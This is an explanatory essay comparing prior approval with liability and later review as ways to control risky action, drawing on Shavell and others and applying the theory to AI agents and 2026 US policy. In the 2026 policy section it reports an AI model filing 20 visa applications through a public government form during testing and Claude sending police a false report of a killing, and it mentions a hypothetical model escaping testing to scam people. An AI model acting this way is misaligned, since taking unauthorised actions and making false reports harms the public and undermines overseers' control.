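# Prior Approval, or Liability and Review Afterwards, as Ways to Control Risky Action

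## Controlling a risky action before or after it happens

Societies control risky actions either before or after they happen. An authority can forbid an action until a reviewer has approved it, as drug regulators do with new medicines. It can also act afterwards, by making the actor pay for any harm, reviewing what the actor did, or having the action reversed. Lawyers and economists call the first approach *ex ante* control and the second *ex post* control, and they have long disagreed about when each works better.

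Much of the theory comes from law and economics, which studies how legal rules affect behaviour. Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, developed a large part of that theory with ordinary hazards in mind, such as car accidents, hotel fires and contaminated food. People now face the same choice between prior approval and later liability or review when they use an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own, such as sending messages or changing files). Governments and companies also face it when they decide who may hold back a frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems of its day.

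### The instruments

Under prior approval, an action may not go ahead until a reviewer permits it. For example, a restaurant may have to pass a safety inspection before it opens. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, also gives the example of a nuclear power plant that its owner lacks authority to run. A reviewer can err by approving an action that turns out to be harmful or by refusing one that would have been beneficial.

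A safety standard is a precaution that the law requires in advance and officials enforce whether or not harm occurs. If the rules require sprinklers in hotels and a hotel operates without them, the authorities can fine the owner even if there has been no fire. An owner who meets the standard can open without having the hotel's plans reviewed or getting permission. Economists often call both prior approval and safety standards "regulation". In Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, for example, regulation means a uniform level of care that every actor must reach before starting the activity.

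Liability is a duty to pay for harm after it has happened, as when a driver who hits a cyclist pays for the ruined bicycle. Under strict liability the driver pays regardless of fault, while under negligence he pays only if he took less care than the court requires, a level lawyers call due care. Negligence is the dominant rule, according to Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, and courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. Negligence resembles a safety standard in that someone has to judge how careful the actor should have been. But officials ordinarily assess compliance with regulation whether or not harm has occurred, whereas a court considers negligence only after someone has suffered a loss, as Shavell (2012) points out in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*.

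Later review means examining an action after someone has taken it, through audit, monitoring or inspection. With income tax, for example, people file their own returns and an auditor later checks some of them. Review is useful because it provides evidence for a fine, a lawsuit or one of the two remaining instruments. It does not stop or repair anything by itself.

Withdrawal is an order that ends a permitted activity once bad evidence has accumulated. For example, a person may lawfully keep ferocious dogs until the neighbours persuade a court that the dogs are dangerous, and the court then orders the owner to give them up. Lawyers call such an order an injunction. Withdrawal stops further activity but leaves past effects in place. Rollback removes those effects by restoring the state that existed before the action, as when a writer who has spoiled a document reopens yesterday's saved version.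 Under liability, by contrast, the victim receives money in place of what was lost. Rollback is possible only where somebody can recover the earlier state, so it cannot be used for a hotel that has burned down.

All of these methods apply somewhere in a sequence that runs from the decision to act, through the act, to harm and then remedy. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) sorts legal methods by the stage of intervention, the type of sanction and who takes the action. Shavell's 2003 chapter distinguishes intervention before acts, after acts and after harm. Prior approval comes before the act. Safety standards apply from before the act onward, and a fine for breaking one can come at any point after the act, with or without harm. Later review starts once there is something to examine. Withdrawal can affect only future acts, so it requires an ongoing activity. Rollback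 does the most good between the act and the harm that would have followed, although it can also serve as a remedy afterwards if the damage is reversible.

Liability comes last on this timeline, but economists value it mainly for its effect before anyone acts. People who expect to pay for accidents have a reason to prevent them, so liability influences their decisions even if no accident ever happens. It works only on people who respond to the prospect of paying. A locked door or a fence around a reservoir also keeps out people who don't care about having to pay or have no money, which is why Shavell separates prevention from sanctions.

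### The basic model of care

Accident law has a simple model of how the prospect of payment affects behaviour. Let *x* be what the actor spends on care, whether in money or in effort valued in money. Let *p(x)* be the probability of an accident at that level of care. It falls as *x* rises, and by less with each further unit of care. Let *h* be the harm, the loss in money that an accident causes. Expected harm is then *p(x)h*, the probability times the loss, and Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, takes the social goal to be the smallest possible total of care and expected harm:

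*x + p(x)h*

Economists write *x\** for the level of care that minimises this total. At *x\**, the last dollar spent on care reduces expected harm by one dollar. In symbols, −*p′(x)h* = 1, where *p′(x)* is the rate at which the probability changes as care increases. Another dollar of care prevents more than a dollar of expected harm below *x\** and less than a dollar above it.

Shavell's numerical example has a harm of 100 and three possible levels of care. The last column shows the actor's expected cost under negligence when the court sets due care at the moderate level.

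| Care | Cost of care, *x* | Chance of accident, *p(x)* | Expected harm, *p(x)h* | Total, *x + p(x)h* | Actor's bill under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 6 |

Moderate care is best for society. Moving from no care to moderate care costs 3 and reduces expected harm by 5. Moving from moderate to high care costs another 3 but reduces expected harm by only 2. If a hundred such actors all took moderate care, they would spend 300 and cause, on average, ten accidents with a total harm of 1,000. With high care, they would spend 600 and cause an average of eight accidents with a total harm of 800, leaving society worse off by 100. The best level of care therefore does not prevent every accident.

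With no liability, the actor bears only the cost of care, so he takes none, and the total expected cost is 15. Under strict liability he pays for both care and accidents, so his expected cost is *x + p(x)h*, which is also the total social cost to be minimised. His options come to 15, 13 and 14, so he chooses moderate care, at 13, out of self-interest. No official has to work out the right level of care or tell him what it is. The court needs to know only the size of the loss, but the actor has to know how much each precaution lowers the risk.

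Negligence also leads the actor to choose moderate care. An actor who takes moderate care owes nothing if an accident happens, so the actor's total cost is 3. High care costs 6 and gives no further protection from liability, and no care leaves an expected cost of 15. The same result holds whenever the court sets due care at *x\**. Taking more care than that costs the actor more without reducing liability. An actor who takes less care bears the full social cost, which is at least *x\* + p(x\*)h* and therefore more than *x\**.

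The two liability rules do differ in what a court must know. To apply negligence, it must find out how much care the actor took and calculate how much he should have taken, which requires knowing what precautions cost and how well they work. A court cannot establish some facts about care, such as how often a driver looked in the rear-view mirror, which is Shavell's example. A driver who fears only a finding of negligence therefore has no reason to look as often as he should. Under strict liability he does have a reason, because he pays for the collision whatever caused it.

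Strict liability and negligence also differ in how they affect how often people take the risky action. Suppose each outing in the numerical case is worth 8 to the actor but costs society 13 even with moderate care, so it should not take place. Under strict liability the actor bears the full 13 and stays at home. Under negligence he bears only the 3 that care costs him, so he goes. Shavell makes the same objection to regulation, which usually governs precautions (a smoke scrubber on a factory) but not the amount of activity (the factory's output).

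Under strict liability, victims who expect full compensation have little reason to take care, though they often could. In a second example of Shavell's, care by the injurer alone reduces the total social cost from 15 to 13, and care by both injurer and victim reduces it to 11. Courts can give victims a reason to take care by refusing compensation to those who were careless, a defence called contributory negligence.

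### When payment is uncertain

The actor's costs match society's only if several assumptions hold. The actor must understand the risk. He must be risk-neutral, so that a 10 percent chance of paying $100,000 matters to him exactly as much as a certain payment of $10,000. The court must measure the harm correctly, which is hard when the loss is a family photograph album or a disabling injury. And the actor must pay in full for every accident he causes.

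Full payment is the assumption on which most of the argument between prior approval and liability turns, and it can fail in two ways. Let *q* be the chance of being held liable: the probability that somebody notices the harm, traces it to the actor and sues successfully. (Shavell defines it more narrowly as the probability of suit, since in his model a suit always succeeds.) Let *w* be the actor's ability to pay, the most that anyone can collect from him, for which Shavell writes *y*. An actor whose *w* is smaller than *h* is judgment-proof, in the jargon of the field, because a court can award the full loss but the victim cannot collect it. What the actor minimises is then

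*x + p(x) · q · min{h, w}*

where min{*h, w*} means the smaller of the harm and the ability to pay. The formula reads from left to right as a series of events. The actor spends *x* on care. With probability *p(x)* an accident happens all the same. With probability *q* somebody then holds the actor to account, and he pays the whole loss if he can afford it and everything he has if he cannot.

When *q* is 1 and *w* is at least *h*, the expression becomes *x + p(x)h* and the actor chooses *x\**. Otherwise the accident costs him less than it costs society, and he takes too little care. Shavell shows that he takes the care that would be right for society if the harm were only *q* · min{*h, w*}. The two shortfalls therefore multiply. A company that can pay for half the harm and has an even chance of being sued takes as much care as if the harm were a quarter of its true size.

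The effect of prior approval and safety standards depends on what the authority knows. It does not depend on *q* or *w* in this way, because the actor must comply whether or not he would ever pay for an accident. In the 1983 model, each actor knows how much harm his own activity could do, while the regulator knows only how such harms are spread across the group. The regulator's best standard is therefore the level of care that suits an actor of average risk. Safer actors then spend too much on precautions and more dangerous ones too little. Liability, even when weak, prompts more care from those who threaten more harm, up to the limit of what they can pay.

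### Shavell's four determinants

The best-known framework for choosing between these two imperfect methods comes from Shavell (1984), *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. He named four factors: differences in knowledge about the risk, the possibility that the actor could not pay fully for the harm, the chance that the actor would not be sued, and administrative costs. He thought existing practice was broadly rational given these factors, with liability governing the typical accident and regulation governing serious hazards to health and the environment. His later work explains whether each factor favors liability or regulation.

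Liability works better when actors know more about a risk than officials do. Officials who do not know how likely anyone is to step on a bare live wire will struggle to set the right penalty for leaving one exposed, whereas an actual injury is evidence of the danger and its size. If the authority knows more, there is a stronger case for acting early. In Shavell's example, the state has learned that an insecticide causes cancer but its users have not, so a ban would affect their behaviour and the threat of liability would not. The state could also tell them, and where it can do so cheaply the argument for early intervention no longer holds. Differences among actors matter as well, because a uniform standard does little damage when everyone poses much the same risk and a great deal when they do not.

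Prior approval or a safety standard has an advantage over liability when the owner could not pay for the harm. A cinema fire can kill many people and a nuclear accident can injure tens of thousands, causing losses far greater than the owner's wealth. Requiring a precaution, or refusing to let the site open until it is in place, does not depend on the owner's ability to pay.

Control beforehand is also better when whoever causes the harm is unlikely to be sued. Food poisoning may be hard to trace to the kitchen it came from, and a cancer that appears long after a nuclear leak has many other possible causes. Someone who pollutes a reservoir is difficult to catch, so a town does better to fence it.

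Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only after harm occurs and most dangerous behaviour harms nobody. Shavell guesses that officials would face at least a thousand times as many cases if they judged dangerous conduct instead of the accidents it causes, though he calls much of that discussion conjectural. Preventing all bad driving would take a police officer in every car. But some precautions are cheap to check. An inspector can easily tell whether a factory's smokestack is high enough, and visiting a random sample of factories may be enough to enforce the rule. Regulation can also be cheaper when pollution affects millions of people a little at a time, because lawsuits become very expensive if each person must prove a loss.

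## The case for relying on liability

The case for liability starts with how little officials know about the risks they regulate. Shavell notes in his 2005 survey that a state with complete information could get the best result by any method, because it could order the right precautions. Officials' lack of information causes more harm under regulation, injunctions and negligence than under strict liability, which does not require them to judge how much care is right.

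Firms usually know more about their own risks than officials do. Engineers at a chemical plant know which valve tends to stick and what a better one would cost. To write a good rule about valves, an official would have to collect those facts from every plant, and the firms would have a reason to overstate the cost. Under strict liability, no official needs to collect them, because the firm pays for any leak and so compares the price of a better valve with the cost of the leaks it would prevent.

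Liability also gives firms a reason to take precautions that no rule mentions. Under rules alone, a firm that must take ten listed precautions has no reason to take an eleventh, even if a new danger has appeared since officials drew up the list. Shavell's result that strict liability leads to the best level of care holds for any number of kinds of care, including those a court cannot observe. For an AI developer, these might include how closely staff read an agent's logs or how quickly they follow up an odd test result.

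Supporters also argue that liability leaves fewer cases to handle. If a hundred actors again each have a 10 percent chance of causing an accident when they take moderate care, prior approval requires a hundred reviews, while strict liability produces about ten claims. Under a negligence rule that works perfectly, courts never find anyone liable, because everyone takes due care. If the chance of an accident were one in ten thousand, officials would carry out ten thousand reviews for every claim. But this comparison leaves out the cost of each case. An official may need five minutes to check a form, whereas a lawsuit may need expert witnesses on both sides, and suits over a new technology with few precedents are likely to be expensive.

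### Strict liability, negligence and the amount of activity

Strict liability, unlike negligence, deters an outing that costs society more than it is worth to the actor. Shavell extends the model of care to show how many outings the actor should make. Let *z* be that number and *b(z)* the total benefit he gets. Each outing costs society *x + p(x)h*, so the best outcome for society is the largest possible value of

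*b(z) − z(x + p(x)h)*

The actor should therefore continue until the benefit of one more outing falls to *x\* + p(x\*)h*, the cost of proper care plus the expected harm that remains. Under strict liability he pays both, so he stops at that point. Under negligence, an actor who takes due care pays only *x\**, so he continues until the benefit falls to that lower figure.

Suppose that each outing again costs the actor 13 under strict liability and 3 under negligence, and that successive outings are worth 20, 16, 12, 8, 4 and 2 to him. He makes two under strict liability and five under negligence. The three extra outings are worth 24 to him and cost society 39, a net loss of 15, even though he takes care every time.

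Courts could in principle treat excessive activity as negligent, but they rarely try. A court can decide that a driver was going too fast, but it would struggle to find out how many trips he made that year, let alone decide how many he should have made.

A weakness of strict liability is that victims who take due care and expect full compensation have no reason to limit their exposure, so pedestrians may walk too often along a dangerous road. Shavell showed that no liability rule based only on how careful each side was can lead both sides to the right levels of both care and activity. Strict liability is better when limiting the injurer's activity matters more than limiting the victim's. This is probably the case when an AI agent damages a stranger's computer systems, since the stranger can hardly avoid the risk by using computers less.

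The choice of rule matters more when more expected harm remains after proper care. Lawyers who write about AI agents worry about this situation. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. Under negligence, a developer that took due care would owe nothing, however many agents it ran. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, gives the example of an autonomous robot that injures a child despite extensive safety precautions. Huq explains in *When Autonomous AI Breaks the Law* that the robot's developer may not be negligent even if the harm was foreseeable. The Commission thinks such a gap justifies changing the law only if reformers show that it is unacceptable given the purpose of liability.

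### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a broader argument against prior approval than the economic one, which compares ways of reducing accidents. In his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*, he argues that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. If problems do appear, he argues, society can deal with them later through ordinary accident and contract law, among other means.

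Thierer contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which innovators must first show that their inventions are safe. He objects that policies designed around the worst outcomes also prevent the best ones. People can see who was hurt by a new product, but nobody can point to the useful product that a reviewer kept from existing. His default makes an exception for serious harm, and much of the dispute about frontier models is over whether they fall within it. His approach also assumes that problems can still be corrected after they appear.

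People who reject prior approval do not always want strong liability in its place. Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed (Part II)*, by a writer who has co-authored work with Thierer, compares AI models to railways, electricity and telecommunications. American law has largely protected providers of those technologies from accident claims when customers misuse them, and the writer wants similar protection for model developers. A developer would still be liable if its own model escaped during internal testing and began to scam people. Liability for misuse would fall mostly on customers, who may be harder to find than the developer and less able to pay.

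Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that some AI harms are impossible to anticipate reliably because they emerge only when people use a system in the real world, and that even their probabilities are unknown. Tran concludes that classifying risks and auditing systems in advance will miss some of these harms, so governments should focus more on compensation and responsibility afterwards.

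Tran looks to strict liability and shared compensation funds rather than concluding that existing liability law is good enough. A claimant normally has to prove a chain of causes, careless conduct or a product defect, and each is hard to prove when a system is opaque and several companies were involved. Unpredictability is also a problematic argument for liability as a means of prevention, because if a harm is truly unforeseeable, the developer does not know how to prevent it either. Strict liability would still compensate victims and discourage risky activity in general, but it could not lead the developer to the right precaution.

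### Finding out about the risk

Actors are unaware of many risks that they could discover by investigating. The argument that actors know best therefore depends on how much reason they have to investigate. Shavell found in 1992 that strict liability gives them the right incentive both to acquire information about risk and to take care.

Suppose, for example, that one product in ten has a hidden defect. A defective product will cause harm of 100 unless its maker fixes it for 20, and a test costing 3 shows whether the defect is there. A maker who does not test should leave the product alone, because the fix would cost 20 and prevent expected harm of only 10. A maker who tests spends 3 and has a one in ten chance of spending another 20, so the expected cost falls from 10 to 5. Testing is better for society, and under strict liability it is also better for the maker, who bears the full cost either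 way.

A negligence rule can instead discourage testing. If the court judges a maker by what he knew, one who never tested was not careless, because the evidence he had did not justify the cost of the fix. He pays nothing, while testing would cost him 5, so he is better off not testing. The court can remove this advantage by treating the failure to test as careless, but it must then decide which tests a competent maker would have run. That requires the kind of expert knowledge that was supposed to be scarce among officials.

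The result for strict liability also depends on the maker being able to pay full damages. A maker with only 15 to lose would not spend 20 on the fix even if he knew about the defect, so he has no reason to run the test. Insolvency is a serious objection to relying on liability for very large harms, and the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages as a partial answer.

### The US administration's position in 2026

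In September 2026 senior figures around President Trump argued that liability should keep AI safe and that new rules were unnecessary. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He urged Congress to refuse the liability exemption that he said AI companies wanted in return for slowing down. That description was loose, because Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had asked for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety while the industry worked on voluntary standards. OpenAI had separately backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for AI harms.

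David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI "czar" and still co-chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers, made the fuller argument. In a post of 13 September, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints at length, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. He wrote that they already had good reason to, because they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack, and because customers disliked models that behaved unpredictably. He also conceded the central premise of the information argument, telling the companies, "I don't see what you see in the lab." Sacks has a financial interest in the industry's rules. His past investments include SpaceX and Facebook, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their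 tech is safe*, and both now belong to groups that develop AI models.

Sacks objected in particular to "a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". Under this form of preemption, a regulator's approval would remove the developer's liability. However, a legislature could require approval and still let victims sue. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, accepts that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause but says this does not make regulation unnecessary. He adds that liability needs suitable rules to work at all.

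The administration began to act on its position in October, when Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On 9 October the Force warned developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and remedy any harm, adding that delays and inadequate corrections "will not be tolerated" (quoted in Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). The warning followed Anthropic's disclosures that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form during testing, and that Claude had sent Philadelphia police a false report of a killing. The Force named no penalties or means of enforcement, TVN24 reported in *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*.

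A duty to disclose makes liability more effective, because victims cannot sue over harm they never learn about. But payment for harm is a limited check on risky behaviour that happens to cause little harm. In the visa case, the State Department had not processed any of the applications, so there was little loss to pay for, even though the same behaviour might do much more damage elsewhere.

The Justice Department went further on 5 November, when it announced a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI, and on 3 December it issued guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies that build or use the technology. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) lists limits on automated authority, continuing monitoring and independent testing among the points the department emphasised. Prosecutors who apply this guidance must assess a company's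 precautions, which again requires official expertise.

The administration may also have weakened the remedy it was recommending. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, who are hostile to the administration's AI policy, write in an opinion piece, *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, that on 12 November the White House urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. If their account is accurate, the change would make developers less exposed to the kind of claim Sacks had relied on.

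### Whether current law reaches the harm

Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak to hold anyone accountable for what AI agents do. Courts have set few precedents on who pays when an agent causes harm or how careful a developer must be. Ben Hayum, a research assistant at the think tank Center for a New American Security, said it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm and whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give.

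Companies are meanwhile trying to settle by contract who is liable. One major AI provider's terms make its business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), though a Senate bill would expose both developers and the businesses that use agents to liability for hacking. This uncertainty weakens the incentive to take care, because a developer and its customer will both spend too little on precautions if each expects the other to pay.

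The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* describes a proposal by Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis. He argues that courts can assign responsibility with familiar legal principles by tracing human choices through five stages: choosing a system's objective, training it, deploying it, instructing it and maintaining it in use. A developer that could not predict a particular output could still be responsible for a known kind of failure. The framework identifies the people who might be responsible, but not how a court should divide liability among them.

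Shavell's analysis of vicarious liability, under which one party pays for harm that another causes, offers some help in dividing liability between developers and businesses. An employer often understands a hazard better than its employees do and can control how they work, so making the employer pay puts the cost on the party best able to reduce the risk. The same reasoning would make developers pay for faults that come from training, and businesses pay when they give an agent more access than its task requires. The drawback is more litigation, since victims have more parties to sue.

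From 9 December 2026, the European Union treats standalone software as a product subject to strict liability. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) presents this as the choice that Sacks was urging on the United States. The comparison holds only in part, because the EU also has an AI Act that imposes duties in advance according to a system's risk. European lawmakers therefore did not treat liability as a substitute for regulation.

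## The case for requiring approval first

The main argument for requiring approval first is that the threat of having to pay for harm weakens over time. By the time payment is due, the company may have no money, the manager who made the decision may have left, and the government may no longer be willing to punish anyone. An approval requirement avoids these problems because it applies when the decision is made.

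Brian Galle, a law professor at Georgetown University, developed this argument in *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* (2015) to counter what he saw as a growing consensus in favour of waiting. Kyle Logue of the University of Michigan, whose work Galle had criticised, replied the following year in *In Praise of (Some) Ex Post Regulation*. Logue saw no such consensus. He thought later liability has advantages under particular conditions, and that the best policy often combines controls before and after the act.

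Galle writes mostly about prices rather than permits. A corrective tax charges an actor in advance for the harm an activity is likely to cause, but does not require the actor to get permission. For example, a government could estimate the average damages courts would award per electronic cigarette and tax each device by that amount, collecting the money before any manufacturer could go bankrupt.

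### Why the threat of payment weakens

Galle begins with a Texas clinic where a four-year-old girl died after staff gave her the wrong dose of a sedative. Her parents won $34.6 million, but the owner had already taken the assets out of the company, and limited liability meant he paid none of it. A rule requiring better training would have applied to the clinic however little money it had. A larger penalty would not have helped. In The Regulatory Review's summary, a company with $10 million in assets faces liquidation whether the penalty is $11 million or $100 million.

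Logue accepts this argument. A tax avoids the problem because it is small and is collected before any harm occurs. If each product has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 million of harm, the right tax is $100 per product, which a company with only $2 million can pay. An order to fit a safety device also works, because the penalty for disobeying only has to make complying cheaper.

Some actors could pay for the harm they cause but misjudge the risk. Logue gives the example of a couple who run a roadside hotel well but don't realise how much harm they risk by going without sprinklers. The local fire authority probably knows better, so it makes sense to require the sprinklers. He thinks the opposite is true of large manufacturers, which tend to know more about their products than the government does and have enough money to pay for accidents.

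Galle argues that large companies also misjudge distant penalties, because the people who run them do not bear the cost. A manager who expects to leave before a fine arrives has little reason to spend money now to avoid it. Logue calls this a serious limitation of later control. Even a short-sighted executive would find it hard to ignore a direct order or a tax due this year.

A company may also expect the government to back down. Large companies can lobby regulators or Congress to reduce a penalty, and officials may worry about the effects of imposing it. According to The Regulatory Review, some experts say the British bank HSBC avoided prosecution over alleged money laundering because a full penalty would have had wide economic effects. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that a government has good reason to announce a policy but later has good reason not to carry it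 out. *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation* (2013) analyses a similar problem, in which governments that cannot commit to refusing bailouts rescue companies in distress, which worsens incentives beforehand. Limits on company debt, set in advance, remove the reason for the rescue.

Logue's answer is to make payment automatic. Workers' compensation and the federal programme for people injured by vaccines pay victims who show that they have suffered harm, without a new vote by lawmakers each time. The people who stand to receive the money also lobby to keep the scheme. This is a good answer where such a scheme already exists, but it helps less with a new hazard, because lawmakers would have to create the scheme while the companies concerned lobbied against it. But prior approval is also open to pressure, since an official who is afraid to fine a large company may also be afraid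 to refuse it a permit.

### Matching the requirement to the actor

The usual objection to early control is that officials know too little to treat different actors differently, so they apply one standard to everyone, as in Shavell's model. Galle argues that a regulator with a little information can avoid much of the resulting error by dividing actors into a few groups.

Suppose four manufacturers sell products whose expected harm per unit is $10, $20, $80 and $90. A single tax at the average of $50 is wrong by $30 or $40 for each. If the regulator can tell the two safer products from the two more dangerous ones, it can set taxes of $15 and $85, which are wrong by $5 for each manufacturer. In Galle's simulations, according to Logue, three prices caused a quarter of the economic loss that a single price did. The Regulatory Review puts the possible reduction at up to 90 percent.

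Galle adds that courts may spend too much on accuracy, since each lawsuit involves a long and expensive effort to find exactly what one defendant owes. Logue agrees that American accident law may go too far in this direction, but he points out that a court that measures the harm learns both how much the injurer should pay and how much the victim should receive. A tax set in advance does not measure what a particular victim has lost.

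Logue also warns that grouping depends on accurate sorting. If makers of dangerous products can easily pass themselves off as safe, setting several prices may produce larger errors than setting one. Galle's simulations show what a regulator could gain from a little information, but they cannot show how easily a real regulator would obtain it.

### Compulsory insurance

Logue's broadest reply to Galle is that compulsory liability insurance could provide many of the same benefits as regulating in advance. An insurer charges a premium now for damages that a court may award years later, so the insured company bears the cost of the risk at once. The insurer can pay the damages if the company cannot. Insurers also group customers by risk and charge those in the same group similar premiums, as Galle wants regulators to do. Unlike a tax authority, an insurer loses customers if it sets its rates badly.

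The insurance has to be compulsory because the companies that most need it have the least reason to buy it. A company with $2 million gains little from insuring itself against a $10 million loss, most of which would fall on other people. A manager who underestimates the risk will think the premium is too high.

Galle doubts that insurers would make managers consider distant costs. He notes that lenders, who also lose money if a huge award bankrupts a company, do little to make borrowers safer. Logue replies that a lawsuit is only one of many reasons a loan might go bad, while paying for lawsuits is a liability insurer's whole business. But Logue accepts that insurers seek profit and do not aim to reduce risk in general. An insurer that pays for safety research may help its competitors as much as itself.

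Compulsory insurance is a requirement set in advance, and it can turn into a private system of prior approval. A company that cannot find an insurer cannot operate, even if no official has looked at its plans. Most American states have set up pools so that drivers whom insurers reject can still get coverage. A legislature that made insurance compulsory for a new technology would have to decide whether an insurer's refusal should be final.

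### Large penalties and influence over courts

Galle's argument that companies lobby against penalties has a counterpart in Glaeser and Shleifer's *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (2001; final version 2003), which tried to explain why American regulatory agencies took over so much of the work of courts between 1887 and 1917. The economic theory of liability suggested that the opposite should have happened, since liability works better when companies can afford to pay damages, and companies were growing richer.

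Glaeser and Shleifer's explanation is that large companies subverted the courts by bribing or intimidating judges, delaying cases for years, hiring much better lawyers than their opponents and using political connections to influence who became a judge. By one estimate Glaeser and Shleifer cite, families of workers killed in industrial accidents received an average of eight months' pay, and about 40 percent received nothing.

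Their model shows why a rule about precautions may survive this kind of pressure better than liability. Suppose a company can spend $1 million on a precaution that reduces the chance of an accident from 5 percent to 1 percent, and inspectors catch half of the companies that don't take it. A fine of just over $2 million is enough to make the company comply, because a 50 percent chance of paying $2 million costs as much on average as the precaution. Under negligence, the company pays only if it skips the precaution and an accident follows, so the penalty has to exceed $20 million. Under strict liability, it has to exceed $25 million, because the precaution reduces the chance of paying by only 4 percentage points.

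Now suppose the company can corrupt the process for $10 million. It will never pay a penalty larger than that, so neither form of liability can make the precaution worthwhile, though the fine for breaking the rule still can. Influence limits what a court can collect much as a lack of money does. A larger company, however, is more likely to be able to pay but also has more to gain from corrupting the court.

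The rule has a cost because inspectors cannot tell which companies the precaution works for, so they require it of all of them. If an accident does $50 million of harm, and the precaution costs each company $1 million and prevents an expected $2 million of harm where it works, the rule is better than doing nothing only if the precaution works for more than half of the companies.

Glaeser and Shleifer do not recommend rules everywhere. They prefer liability where courts are hard to corrupt, because it does not force anyone to take useless precautions. They think it may be best to do nothing where officials are very easy to corrupt. They describe a Russian anti-monopoly commission of the 1990s that left large enterprises alone and listed small firms such as bakeries, which often had to pay bribes to be removed. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* objects more generally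 that courts and regulators are both open to bias and subversion, so neither is always preferable.

Courts can also fail through honest error. *Efficient Regulation* (Shleifer, 2010) argues that regulation is so common mainly because courts do not settle disputes cheaply, predictably and impartially. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) adds that unpredictable verdicts discourage companies from starting useful activities. On this view, safety standards set in advance can encourage innovation, because companies know what the law requires before they invest.

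### How approval works as a decision

Under prior approval, somebody has to decide on each proposal, often without enough evidence to be sure. The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A medicine stays off the market unless the drug company shows that it is safe and works, whereas dogs stay where they are unless the neighbours who want them removed show a court that the animals are dangerous. Thierer and supporters of the precautionary principle disagree about which side should bear this burden for new technologies.

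Putting the burden of proof on the applicant partly answers the argument that firms know more than officials. A firm that withholds what it knows does not get approval, so it has a reason to run tests and report the results. It also has a reason to report only the good results, so a reviewer does better to specify the tests in advance and ask for all the results.

The reviewer must also decide how much evidence is enough. Kaplow (2015), a Harvard law professor, treats the burden of proof for proposed conduct separately from its effect on incentives. The distinction matters because a judge who rules on a past accident can influence only later behaviour, whereas a reviewer decides whether the proposed action happens at all. The reviewer should therefore compare what society would gain and lose from this action. Let *b* be the benefit if the action turns out well, *h* the harm if it turns out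 badly, and *r* the probability, given the evidence, that it turns out badly. Approval is worthwhile if (1 − *r*)*b* is greater than *rh*, which means that

*r < b / (b + h)*

If the possible harm is ten times the benefit, a reviewer should refuse any proposal with more than about a 9 percent chance of turning out badly. If the harm is a hundred times the benefit, the limit is about 1 percent. A civil court normally asks only which side is more likely to be right. A reviewer who used that test and put the burden on opponents would approve a proposal with a 40 percent chance of disaster.

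A stricter threshold reduces wrong approvals but increases wrong refusals. The table shows this for 1,000 invented proposals, 900 beneficial and 100 harmful. Refusing a beneficial proposal loses its value of 1. The last two columns give the total loss from both errors when approving a harmful proposal causes a loss of 10 and when it causes a loss of 100.

| Threshold | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals | Total loss, harm of 10 | Total loss, harm of 100 |
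|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Lenient | 40 | 30 | 430 | 4,030 |
| Moderate | 15 | 120 | 270 | 1,620 |
| Strict | 4 | 400 | 440 | 800 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

If each harmful action does 10 units of harm, the moderate threshold is best. The strict one would prevent another 11 harmful actions, avoiding 110 units of harm, but would also block another 280 beneficial ones. At 100 units each, preventing those 11 actions avoids 1,100 units of harm, and the strict threshold is best. At 1,000 units each, even the strict threshold would result in a net loss of 4,400, and refusing everything would be better. A ban therefore makes sense when the possible harm is very large and the available tests cannot identify dangerous proposals well enough.

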